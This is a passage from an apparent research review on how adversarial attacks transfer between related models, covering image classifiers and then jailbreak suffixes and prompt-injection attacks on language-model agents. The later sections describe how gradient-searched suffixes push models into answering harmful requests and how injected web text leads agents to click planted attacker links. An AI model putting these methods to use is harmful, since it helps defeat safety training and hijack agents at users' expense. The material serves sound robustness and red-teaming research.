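The score is circular as an explanation of transfer. It also reflects how strong the source model's attacks are and how vulnerable the victim is, and averaging the two directions doesn't remove these effects. A model that produces strong attacks and is easy to fool will seem similar to almost every other model. Choosing models of similar accuracy reduces this problem only if accuracy and vulnerability are correlated.

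Hwang and colleagues provide one check that doesn't depend on attacks. If high-scoring models are alike, they should make similar errors on ordinary images, so combining their predictions should help less. Across 2,346 pairs, the correlation between the score and the benefit of combining two models was −0.32. Combining five models from a single cluster reduced errors by 12.6% compared with the average member. The reduction was 14.1% for models from five different clusters and 14.0% for five picked at random. The score therefore measures something beyond vulnerability to attack, although choosing models from different clusters was barely better than choosing them at random.

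### Convolutional networks and transformers

A more recent benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers the widest gap between architectures, the one between convolutional networks and vision transformers. They made adversarial images on a ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and tested them on three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers. A widely used multi-step attack, which adds momentum so that each step partly continues the last, fooled the convolutional networks 37.4% to 57.9% of the time (50% on average) and the transformers 14.5% to 28.1% of the time (23% on average).

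This comparison uses a single source model, so the gap could mean that convolutional networks are easier to fool. The benchmark also includes ten attacks made on a vision transformer, ViT. One of them, Token Gradient Regularization, fooled the same three convolutional networks 73% of the time on average and the three transformers other than ViT 69% of the time. The slightly higher rate on convolutional networks, even with a transformer as the source, suggests that they are indeed easier to fool.

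The two sources together allow only a rough estimate of the same-family advantage, because the ResNet and ViT attacks use different methods. On the six victims that neither attack was made on, the ResNet attack did 24 points better on convolutional networks, and the ViT attack did 4 points better on them. Half the difference between these gaps gives an estimate of 10 points, much less than the raw gap of 24. Repeating the calculation with each of the ten ViT attacks gives results between −12 and 13 points, with nine positive and a median of about 10.

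A stronger attack can narrow the gap in success rates between families without reducing the relative difference in odds. The strongest input-transformation attack that Wang and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 fooled the convolutional victims 98.7% of the time and the transformers 94.8% of the time, a gap of only 4 points. Odds are a better guide at rates this high, and the convolutional victims' odds of being fooled were about 4.1 times those of the transformers, compared with 3.3 times under the momentum attack. However, this difference no longer protected the transformers much in practice.

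In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) use a better design for measuring the effect: they test several sources from each side on the same victims. Their main interest was *adversarial training*, a defence in which a model learns from images altered to fool it. They trained 36 architectures this way and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer test, they used small versions of three convolutional networks and one transformer as sources, and seven larger convolutional networks and one larger transformer as victims. Every source and victim had a standard version and an adversarially trained, or "robust", version.

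Awad and colleagues report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer. Applying the additive model to their results for individual pairs also gives the same-family advantage for convolutional networks and transformers, which is the extra accuracy the victim loses when it and the source are both convolutional networks or both transformers.

| Source and victim | Victim's accuracy under attack | Same-family advantage |
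|---|---|---|
| Standard source, standard victim | 32.9% | 16 points |
| Robust source, robust victim | 13.2% | 14 points |
| Robust source, standard victim | 26.6% | 4 points |
| Standard source, robust victim | 48.1% | 5 points |

Attacks transferred better between models of the same architecture type, but mainly when the models also shared a training type. The source and victim architectures each included only one transformer, so adding another could change these estimates considerably.

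Sharing a training type has an effect similar to sharing a family. Switching from a standard to a robust source lowered accuracy by a further 35 points on robust victims, but by only 6 points on standard victims. Robust sources were therefore stronger by about 21 points on average, and a match in training type added about 14 points on top of that. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so attacks on those parts work on many models.

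They call the combination of robust source and robust victim the most striking, because accuracy fell to 13.2%. But the robust victims were less accurate to begin with, classifying 64% of the undistorted images correctly on average, compared with 78% for the standard victims. Attacks from robust sources removed about 51 percentage points of accuracy from the robust victims and 52 from the standard ones. The robust victims still lost a larger share of their original accuracy, 80% compared with 66%. The comparison between sources does not have this problem, because it uses the same victims.

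The same results show that a family name can be misleading. Among the standard models, attacks from MobileNetV2 reduced MobileNetV3's accuracy to 21.3%, whereas attacks from EfficientNet-B0 reduced it to 5.4%. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the elements MobileNetV3 borrows from EfficientNet. That may be part of the reason, but EfficientNet-B0 was also the strongest standard source overall. Under its attacks, MobileNetV3's accuracy was about 14 points below the average for all seven convolutional victims. The gap was about 16 points under attacks from MobileNetV2 and only 6 points under attacks from DenseNet-121. After allowing for attack strength, both MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 look related to MobileNetV3.

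### Does measured similarity predict transfer?

If related models share weaknesses because they process images alike, attacks should transfer better between models with more similar representations. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 20 convolutional networks and 14 types of attack. They compared the activations of every layer in one network with those of every layer in another and averaged the results. Similarity did not correlate consistently with transfer across the networks for any attack. SqueezeNet and MNASNet were the most similar pair but had one of the lowest transfer rates for some attacks. A second score, which compared only layers at similar depths, was no better at predicting transfer.

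This is weaker evidence against a family effect than it seems. All 20 networks were convolutional, and their similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Transfer rates varied little too. Eight of the 14 attacks averaged between 92% and 94%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A correlation can show up only if both quantities vary. The rates are also puzzling, since attacks succeeded only 87% of the time on the networks they were made for. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which averaged about 93% here, transferred worst in the study by Su and colleagues.

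Klause and Bunzel found that a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests, could sometimes predict transfer well. For black-box attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate. For white-box attacks, it did worse than always guessing the average. Even the successful predictions may have little to do with similarity, because the tree also received the number of layers in each network. That number can largely identify the network, and a random split of the pairs lets the tree learn how vulnerable each network is from the training pairs. A better test would keep some networks out of the training data altogether.

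### Commercial vision services

The most substantial counter-evidence comes from real products. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different source models (including ResNet, VGG and Inception networks), training methods and attacks into 180 settings. For each of two tasks, they made 200 adversarial images per setting, or 36,000 per task. In object recognition, average error rates ranged from 6% on Alibaba's service to 23% on Google's, and no source architecture was clearly best.

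The victim mattered far more than most properties of the source. In a regression on the results from the ResNet sources, which service was attacked explained 64.5% of the variation in error rates. Adding the source's pretraining and how its training data was treated raised this to 65.6%, and adding the choice of attack raised it to 89.9%. Adding the source's depth made no visible difference. Adversarial training of the source raised the error rate by only about 1 point, compared with the 6 points that Awad and colleagues found on standard victims.

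Mao and colleagues also questioned whether "similarity" between models is a meaningful idea. They expected pretraining on the full ImageNet collection to make a source more like a commercial model, and so to raise transfer on every measure. Instead, it raised the *matching rate* (the share of images for which the service returns the same wrong label as the source) by 2.0 points but lowered the error rate by 1.8 points. They argued that pretraining can't have made the models both more and less similar.

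That argument assumes that similarity is a single quantity and that both measures should follow it. For instance, a pretrained source might make more plausible errors, which a service would be more likely to repeat, even if its attacks caused fewer errors overall. The conflict also didn't appear in the second task, classifying faces as male or female, where pretraining raised both error rates, by 1.9 points for women's faces and 1.3 points for men's.

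The study could have hidden a family effect, mainly because nobody outside the companies knew which architectures the services used. If all four services used designs unrelated to ResNet, VGG and Inception, the results cannot show how well attacks transfer within a family. If some services were related to one source and some to another, averaging across them could make the sources look equal. So although the study found no architecture that was best for attacking an unknown service, there could still be a large family effect when the service's architecture is known.

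The source models were also much weaker than those in the laboratory studies. Mao and colleagues trained them on ten object categories with about 500 images each, and some started from random weights. A ResNet with so little training may not have learned the same features as a commercial ResNet trained on far more images. Experiments by Hwang and colleagues suggest that differences in training could greatly reduce transfer, since changing only the training method cut transfer between two ResNet-50s from about 69% to 26%.

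Success was also harder to measure, because the services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues decided by hand which labels counted as correct, and ignored labels below a confidence of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. An attack that only lowered the confidence of the right label could therefore count as a success. At such low success rates, a family effect would also be small in percentage points.

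These differences can explain why the commercial study found no family effect when the laboratory studies did, but they don't prove that the commercial services had one. Testing this directly would require victims with known architectures and the scale and training data of a commercial service. Either way, an attacker who couldn't identify the victim gained more from choosing a better attack than from choosing a different source. The single-step attack caused about 12 points more errors than the Carlini and Wagner attack, a larger difference than any Mao and colleagues found between source architectures.

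## Why would related models fail on the same inputs?

Attacks on image classifiers often transfer better between related models, but the advantage varies with the attack, the training method and the size of the distortion. A short calculation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, by Demontis, Melis and colleagues, accounts for much of this. They treat an attack as a small step that raises the source model's error, and calculate how the same step affects the victim model.

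### One step along the source's gradient

A classifier's *loss* measures how wrong its answer is for a given image. Training lowers the loss, and an attacker tries to raise it. The *gradient* used in an attack lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together these numbers form an arrow in a space with one dimension per pixel. The arrow points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length, called the *norm*, is the rate of that rise.

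Let gₛ and gᵥ be the gradients of the source and the victim at the same image. The attacker can calculate only gₛ, and so takes a step δ of size e in that direction:

δ = e × gₛ / ‖gₛ‖

For a small step, the victim's loss rises according to how far the step goes in the direction of the victim's own gradient:

rise in victim's loss ≈ δ · gᵥ = e × ‖gᵥ‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A white-box attacker, who can see inside the victim, would step along gᵥ, making the cosine 1 and the rise e × ‖gᵥ‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box damage that the transferred attack achieves.

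If e is 0.5 and the victim's gradient has a norm of 2, a white-box attack would raise the loss by 1. A related source whose gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the victim's raises the loss by 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, while an unrelated source with a cosine of 0.2 raises it by 0.2. If the victim gives a wrong answer once its loss has risen by 0.5, only the related source's attack succeeds. If a rise of 0.1 is enough, both succeed, and a tester who used only such a fragile victim would see no family effect.

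Step size matters in the same way. To raise the loss by 0.5, the related source needs a step of about 0.42 and the unrelated one a step of 1.25. Steps between those sizes succeed only from the related source, while smaller steps fail from both sources and larger ones succeed from both. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn about large steps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. A common test lets each pixel value change by up to 16 out of 255, which can damage an image enough to cause errors even in models with no adversarial direction in common. They recommend a limit of 4.

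Each explanation for a transferred attack corresponds to a different part of the formula. A soft victim has a large gradient or needs only a small rise in loss. The cosine measures how closely the source's and victim's gradients align. The length of the source's gradient cancels out, so a strong source is one whose gradient points roughly the same way as those of many victims, related or not. The cosine stays the same when source and victim swap roles, so the asymmetry Wu and colleagues found must come from the victims' sensitivity or from what happens beyond a small step.

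In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√784, or 0.04, positive or negative. This is why random noise did so little in the first transfer experiments. By this standard, even the unrelated source in the example, with a cosine of 0.2, has something in common with the victim.

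### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained sources and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images and used six types of learning algorithm, including neural networks, support vector machines and random forests. Each type had a less complex version and a more complex one that could fit its training data more freely. For the types that have gradients, a higher cosine between the source's and victim's gradients correlated with a higher ratio of transferred errors to white-box errors, as the formula predicts. Measuring the cosine doesn't require an attack, but it requires the victim's gradient, so a black-box attacker can't use it to choose a source.

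The victim's sensitivity also mattered. Within each type of algorithm, the more complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool. Comparisons between types were less reliable. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable, probably because vulnerability also depends on how much the loss must rise to change the answer. Doubling every score a classifier produces would double both its gradient and the required rise.

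Complexity had the opposite effect on source models. Attacks made on simpler models transferred better on average, even when those models were trained on only a fifth of the source data. A complex model's loss has many small peaks whose positions depend on the particular training images. An attack that ends on one of these peaks may fail even against a model of the same type trained on other images. Demontis and colleagues found much the same patterns in Android malware detectors, where the attacker could only add features so that the program would still work.

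### Smoother source models

The formula uses the gradient at the original image, but most attacks take many steps and recalculate the gradient after each. If the source's gradient changes direction quickly, the later steps follow bends that other models may not have. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, therefore studied the *smoothness* of source models, meaning how slowly the gradient changes as the image changes. (They measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which is smaller for smoother models.)

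Sources adversarially trained on slightly distorted images produce attacks that transfer better than those from standard models, but sources trained on heavily distorted images produce attacks that transfer worse. As the training distortions grew, the sources quickly became smoother and then levelled off, while their gradients became steadily less similar to those of ordinary victim models. The gain in smoothness probably outweighs the loss of similarity when the distortions are small, but not when they are large. Consistent with this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks can transfer poorly between two models of the same architecture if only one of them has had robust training.

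Across many ways of training the source model, gradient similarity correlated with the transfer success rate at 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the victim and the size of the distortion. Smoothness correlated with it at 0.41 to 0.77, and together the two explained 69% to 92% of the variation in success rate. Smoothness mattered more for larger distortions, as one would expect if similar gradients at the original image help only while they keep their direction. For one ResNet-50 victim, raising the distortion limit from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the correlation for smoothness from 0.54 to 0.75 and lowered it for similarity from 0.91 to 0.76.

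These results partly conflict with the advice to use simple, strongly regularised sources. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the smoothest models were usually not the best sources, because another training method gave gradients more similar to the victims'. On a second set of images, the smoother models did better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that common ways of augmenting the training data made gradients less similar. Strong use of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, cut the success rate against the ResNet-50 from 54% to 19%. This may partly explain why, in the study by Hwang and colleagues, changing only the training method greatly reduced transfer between copies of one architecture.

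Even the length of training affects how specific an attack is to its source model. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) attacked a ResNet-50 after every pass through its training data and tested the resulting images on nine other networks. Transfer peaked soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, the size of the training steps, and then declined. The *sharpness* of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises when the model's weights (not the image) change, dropped at the same time as transfer peaked. Training methods designed to avoid sharp solutions improved transfer further, which suggests that sharpness itself affects transfer. Gubri and colleagues think that long training leads to solutions too specific to one model.

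### The dispute over what models share

The gradient calculation doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such models learn the same fragile patterns from their data. They use *feature* for any numerical property f(x) of an image x, such as how furry it looks. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

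useful: average of y × f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so a classifier will use both kinds if they are useful. Any model trained on data that contains useful non-robust features may learn them, and an attack that reverses those features will work on every model that has learned them.

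To test whether attacks exploit useful features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a ResNet-50 placed it in the next class on the list, then labeled the image as that class. For example, a picture of a cat was labeled "deer", although a person would still see a cat. When they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels, it classified 43.7% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

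To produce this result, the slight alterations must have contained patterns that also help to identify deer in real photographs. A network that had learned from the visible content of the images would call ordinary cats "deer" and score close to zero. Accuracy was higher, at 63.3%, when Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, but that version is weaker evidence because the alterations can then also add traces of the visible features.

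To connect these patterns to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often attacks made on the original ResNet-50 fooled ordinary models of that architecture. This supports the idea that attacks transfer to models that use the same fragile features. However, the test used only one source model, so the architectures that learned best may simply have been the easiest to fool from any source. That explanation is less likely because the pattern also held when an attack counted only if it produced one chosen wrong label. Repeating the test with a source of a different architecture would show whether the ranking of the five architectures changes.

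In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues showed that architecture and training method are not the whole cause of vulnerability. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a robust model, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Under a mild attack, it classified 48% of images correctly, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some attacks exploit only a flaw in one model. To show this, Nakkiran made attacks that pushed one ResNet-18 towards a chosen wrong label while keeping ten other ResNet-18s on the correct one. Nakkiran then tested whether the attacks also produced the chosen label on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used to make them.

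| Attack | Success on the source | Success on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit on each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Built not to transfer, limit on each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard, limit on total change | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Built not to transfer, limit on total change | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The source model and the new model had the same architecture and training data and differed mainly in their random starting weights, but nearly every attack built not to transfer failed on the new model. Separately trained models can hardly be more closely related than these, yet they can still have weaknesses they don't share.

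Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks. The new network classified only 2.5% to 2.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 24% to 33% when the altered images came from standard attacks. It usually gave the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible content. Nakkiran concluded that these attacks contain no useful features of the target class. But the method may exaggerate the result. Keeping the ten other models' predictions correct can add evidence for the original class to the image, and this would also teach a new network to label cats "deer".

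In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such flaws exist and say they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They also point out that a new network could learn nothing useful from the attacks that failed to transfer, which fits their explanation of transfer. That seems right, because Nakkiran's experiment refutes the claim that all attacks exploit shared features, but not the narrower claim that attacks that transfer usually do.

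Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* by Eric Wallace, suggests the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which the new network recovers the old one from examples of its errors. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying the old one's weights. It could still be copying the old network's features, but they regard that as a restatement of their own explanation.

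An attack can also be specific to one model without being designed that way. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, trained copies of a traffic-sign classifier that differed only in their random choices. One type of attack used only the classifier's answers and searched for a change to the image just large enough to alter them. Only 6.5% of the altered images that fooled one copy also fooled another. Such a change moves an image barely across one model's boundary between two classes, so a small difference in another model's boundary is enough to defeat it. A low transfer rate between closely related models may therefore mean only that the attack stopped too early.

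The two sides can both be right if a typical attack is a mixture. Nakkiran describes the source's gradient as having one component that follows real features of the data and another that is specific to the model. Standard attacks use both, while the specially built ones are meant to use only the model-specific component. In the formula, a larger shared component means a higher cosine.

### Shared data or shared architecture

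These results don't establish whether all models trained on the same data share these features, or mainly those with the same architecture. Ilyas and colleagues used the same data throughout, so they couldn't compare models trained on different data, and Nakkiran tested only one architecture. In their later response, Ilyas and colleagues also allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the fragile features.

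*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) suggests that sharing an underlying network and sharing pretraining and training data both help attacks transfer between detectors. The network mattered more for one attack, and the pretraining and data mattered more for another. A shared network might make detectors sensitive to the same small changes, while shared data might lead them to learn the same cues. These explanations are guesses, because the study didn't measure gradients or representations.

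*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) gives a more detailed account of how data could lead to similar gradients. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that represent different concepts overlap. Changing the input along one direction then affects several concepts at once, which an attacker can exploit. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack from the arrangement of these directions. Attacks found by ordinary optimisation matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

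How a network arranges its features depends on which features tend to occur together in the training data. As the arrangements in two networks became more alike, the transfer of attacks between them rose from 5% to 98%. Shared data could therefore plausibly lead to shared weakness, although the transfer result comes from artificial tasks in which the experimenters controlled the overlap. Attacks on image transformers also showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues present overlap as one sufficient cause of vulnerability and don't rule out others.

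It is also unclear how separate the fragile features are from the ones people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust features. If so, an attack aimed at the more robust features should affect many models, which would fit the finding that attacks transfer well from slightly robust source models.

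### Where the gradient account stops

The calculation holds for small steps, or for larger ones if the victim's loss is nearly linear. *FlyHack* (2026) shows how it can mislead outside those conditions. The study compares 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, which share an architecture and training objective, with six convolutional networks, two of each size. The average cosine was 0.14 between fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. With distortions of a fixed size, attacks transferred 61% of the time between fly models and 50% between same-size networks, the order the cosines predict. When each distortion was only large enough to fool its source model, the order reversed, with 15% transferring between fly models and 29% between same-size networks. One possible reason is that smaller distortions were enough to fool the fly models, so attacks made on them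 were too weak to fool another model.

The 50% rate is harder to explain, because with a slightly negative cosine, a small step should on average lower the victim's loss. Either the cosines varied widely around their average, or the distortions were too large for the gradient at the original input to describe their effect.

Some victims have no useful gradient. A random forest is one example, because it combines the votes of many decision trees and its answer changes in jumps. Yet attacks made on most of the other digit classifiers fooled the forests, even with small distortions. Demontis and colleagues found that one tree checked whether a particular pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Almost any attack that brightened it would have worked, so the forest was easy to fool whether or not it was related to the source model.

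Attacks on language models fit the calculation even less well. Text consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients to guess which replacement will help, but gradients estimate the effect of a small change, and that estimate may be badly wrong for a whole token. A persuasive request differs even more from the image case. The attacker may rewrite the entire message, so there is no original input from which to measure a small change, and success depends on a long answer that a judge has to score.

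The cosine between input gradients is hard to define for two language models from different developers, because they often divide text into different tokens and represent those tokens with different numbers of dimensions. Representation similarity avoids this problem by comparing how the two models arrange the same set of prompts.

The idea of shared features carries over to text more easily. Models trained on similar text could learn the same useful but exploitable pattern, such as following instructions that sound official, even if nobody can compare their gradients. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Nakkiran tested this, since their experiments used only images.

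## Do attacks on language models and agents transfer better within a family?

Research on text attacks began with a claim that they transfer very widely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used a source model's gradients to search for a *suffix*, a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. Most of these suffixes are nonsense to a human reader. Some that worked on small open models also worked on commercial ones such as GPT-3.5, which led to a belief that they transfer to almost any model.

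Meade and colleagues tested that belief on 13 open models. They optimised suffixes on three groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had found effective as sources, then measured how much the suffixes raised each victim's rate of harmful answers. Suffixes from two of the groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the two Vicuna-only groups had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

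The few successes don't correspond to model families. Vicuna and Guanaco both inherited weights from Meta's LLaMA models, but MosaicML pretrained MPT separately. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they found little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 may be related to Vicuna in another way, because Vicuna's developers trained their model on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

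Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't transfer to Llama-2-13B-Chat, or the other way round. However, this test could barely have detected a family effect in either direction, because the 13B model is almost unbreakable by this method. Even suffixes optimised directly on it raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Nearly any suffix would therefore fail against the 13B model, and optimising on it produced hardly any working attacks that could transfer to the 7B model.

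The victim's safety training mattered much more. The Llama-2, Gemma and Starling models had all gone through *preference optimisation*, which favours the answers that people or another model prefer. Other models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Some of these refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably, but suffixes broke them faster and more often, and suffixes from various sources transferred to them. Meade and colleagues built two of the imitation-trained models from the same pretrained weights as Llama-2-7B-Chat, so models with the same pretrained weights evidently can differ in resistance. A tester whose related victims are imitation-trained and whose unrelated victims are not could easily mistake the effect of safety training for a family effect.

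### Two competitions to attack agents

In two public competitions, people wrote attacks against *agents*, language models that can use tools such as email or a code editor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition.

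One study of an attack competition reports that models from the same developer have similar patterns of vulnerability. Transfer rates were high between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But a high rate between models from the same developer isn't enough to establish a family effect. The study also lists OpenAI's o3 among the best sources of transferable attacks and o3-mini among the most vulnerable targets, so attacks from o3 would probably do well on o3-mini even if different companies had made the two models. In addition, o3 joined the competition late, when participants had already had time to refine their attacks, so its strength as a source may partly reflect timing.

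One attack from this competition gives a better clue. Participants could reuse its text by changing only the harmful task. It succeeded on 58%, 50% and 45% of the target behaviours on three Google models, and on 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the most vulnerable models overall, so general weakness can't easily explain why the attack did better on all three Google models. However, this is a single attack, and the organisers presented it as an example of one that works widely.

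For the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues give some transfer rates between particular models. The most useful are for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust victim. Of the 150 attacks in the rerun that had first broken Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least 12% also broke Opus. The rate was 1% to 5% for attacks that had first broken GPT-5 (163 attacks), GPT-5.1 (109) or xAI's Grok 4 (182). Opus is the victim in every case, so its weakness can't explain the difference. The odds of breaking Opus were at least 2.6 times as high for attacks that had first broken Sonnet, its relative, as for the others.

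The totals also support better transfer within a family. Of the roughly 67 attacks that worked on Opus, at least 22 had first succeeded against Opus itself and at least 18 against Sonnet. The 2,485 attacks from the other 11 models therefore produced at most about 27 successes on Opus, or about 1%.

Source strength could still account for much of this. Sonnet was very robust, with only 1.0% of attempts against it succeeding, and Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks from robust models transferred better to nearly every victim. Attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5, a third Anthropic model that was slightly less robust, succeeded on Opus no more than 10% of the time. Testing this with the additive model would also require comparing attacks from Sonnet and GPT-5 on several unrelated victims. If Sonnet's attacks had the same advantage in odds over GPT-5's there, being in the same family as Opus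 would add nothing to their success.

Competitions also make it harder to identify an attack's source model, because participants could discover an attack on one model, adapt it and submit it against another. The second model may then be credited as the source. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may inflate transfer. It could also inflate or hide a family effect, depending on which models participants tried next.

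Some of the evidence clearly favours a shared weakness. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A new model's developer was also a poor predictor of how it would do. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the rerun attacks, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed on only 16%, even though the largest group of rerun attacks (344) had first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

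### Six models and the same 630 attacks

In *It's a TRAP!*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same attacks, which removed the uncertainty about where the attacks came from. They tested web-browsing agents on copies of six popular sites, including Gmail and Amazon. Combining 18 everyday tasks with 35 injected texts gave 630 attacks per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site. They then calculated how many of the attacks that worked on each model also worked on each of the others.

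| Model | Successful attacks (of 630) | Everyday tasks completed without an attack | Average share that also worked on the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 89% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 22% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 83% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 61% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 61% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 67% | 39.1% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better from more robust models. Their table fits this perfectly, but largely because of how they calculated the rates. For example, 71 attacks worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Dividing by the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 gives a transfer rate of 88.8% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1, while dividing by the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1 gives 26.0% in the other direction. Nobody had optimised the attacks on either model, so the choice of which one to call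 the source only changes the denominator.

Llama 4 Maverick shows that a model can be a good source in this sense without having good defences. It completed only 22% of the everyday tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it got lost before it could click anything. Yet the few attacks that succeeded against it had the second-highest transfer rate.

A fairer measure of overlap is the odds ratio, which is the same in both directions. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B are the only pair from one developer, OpenAI. Of the 630 attacks, 65 worked on both, 15 only on GPT-5, 106 only on GPT-OSS-120B and 444 on neither:

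odds ratio = (65 × 444) / (15 × 106) ≈ 18

The odds of an attack working on one OpenAI model were thus about 18 times as high when it worked on the other as when it failed there. GPT-5's odds ratios with other developers' models were both higher and lower than that: about 79 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 32 with Llama 4 Maverick, 14 with DeepSeek-R1 and 12 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The additive model, fitted to the logarithms of the odds ratios for all 15 pairs, predicts about 20 for the OpenAI pair, slightly more than the actual 18. This pair therefore shows no sign of a same-developer advantage, although one pair can't rule it out.

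Even the least similar pair, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, had an odds ratio of about 6. Some attacks worked better than others on every model, partly because of their form. Planted buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successes across all models, and for 77 of GPT-5's 80.

### Why attacks on strong models work on weaker ones

Suppose that 100 attacks differ only in strength, and that every model fails on all attacks above its own threshold. A robust model fails on the strongest 10, and a weaker one on the strongest 40. All 10 attacks that break the robust model also break the weaker one, a transfer rate of 100%. Only 10 of the 40 attacks that break the weaker model also break the robust one, a rate of 25%. These rates would be the same whether or not the two models came from the same developer.

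Real results roughly fit this pattern. Korgul and colleagues describe the attacks that worked on GPT-5 as roughly a subset of those that worked on weaker models. In the competition, attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The threshold example works just as well if successful attacks are merely more persuasive or better written, so this pattern doesn't require the more fundamental weaknesses that Dziemian and colleagues suggest. Either way, a tester who uses only a robust source will see high transfer almost everywhere and may conclude too quickly that family doesn't matter. With only a weak source, transfer will be high mainly to other weak models, which will look like a family effect if they include the source's relatives.

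A real family effect would produce exceptions to the robustness ranking, such as attacks that break a robust relative of the source but fail on weaker, unrelated models. In the competition, attacks that had broken Opus failed 19% to 56% of the time on other models, all of which were less robust. Unreliable attacks could explain most of these apparent exceptions, and only repeated attempts on each model would show which are real.

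### Attackers trained on one model

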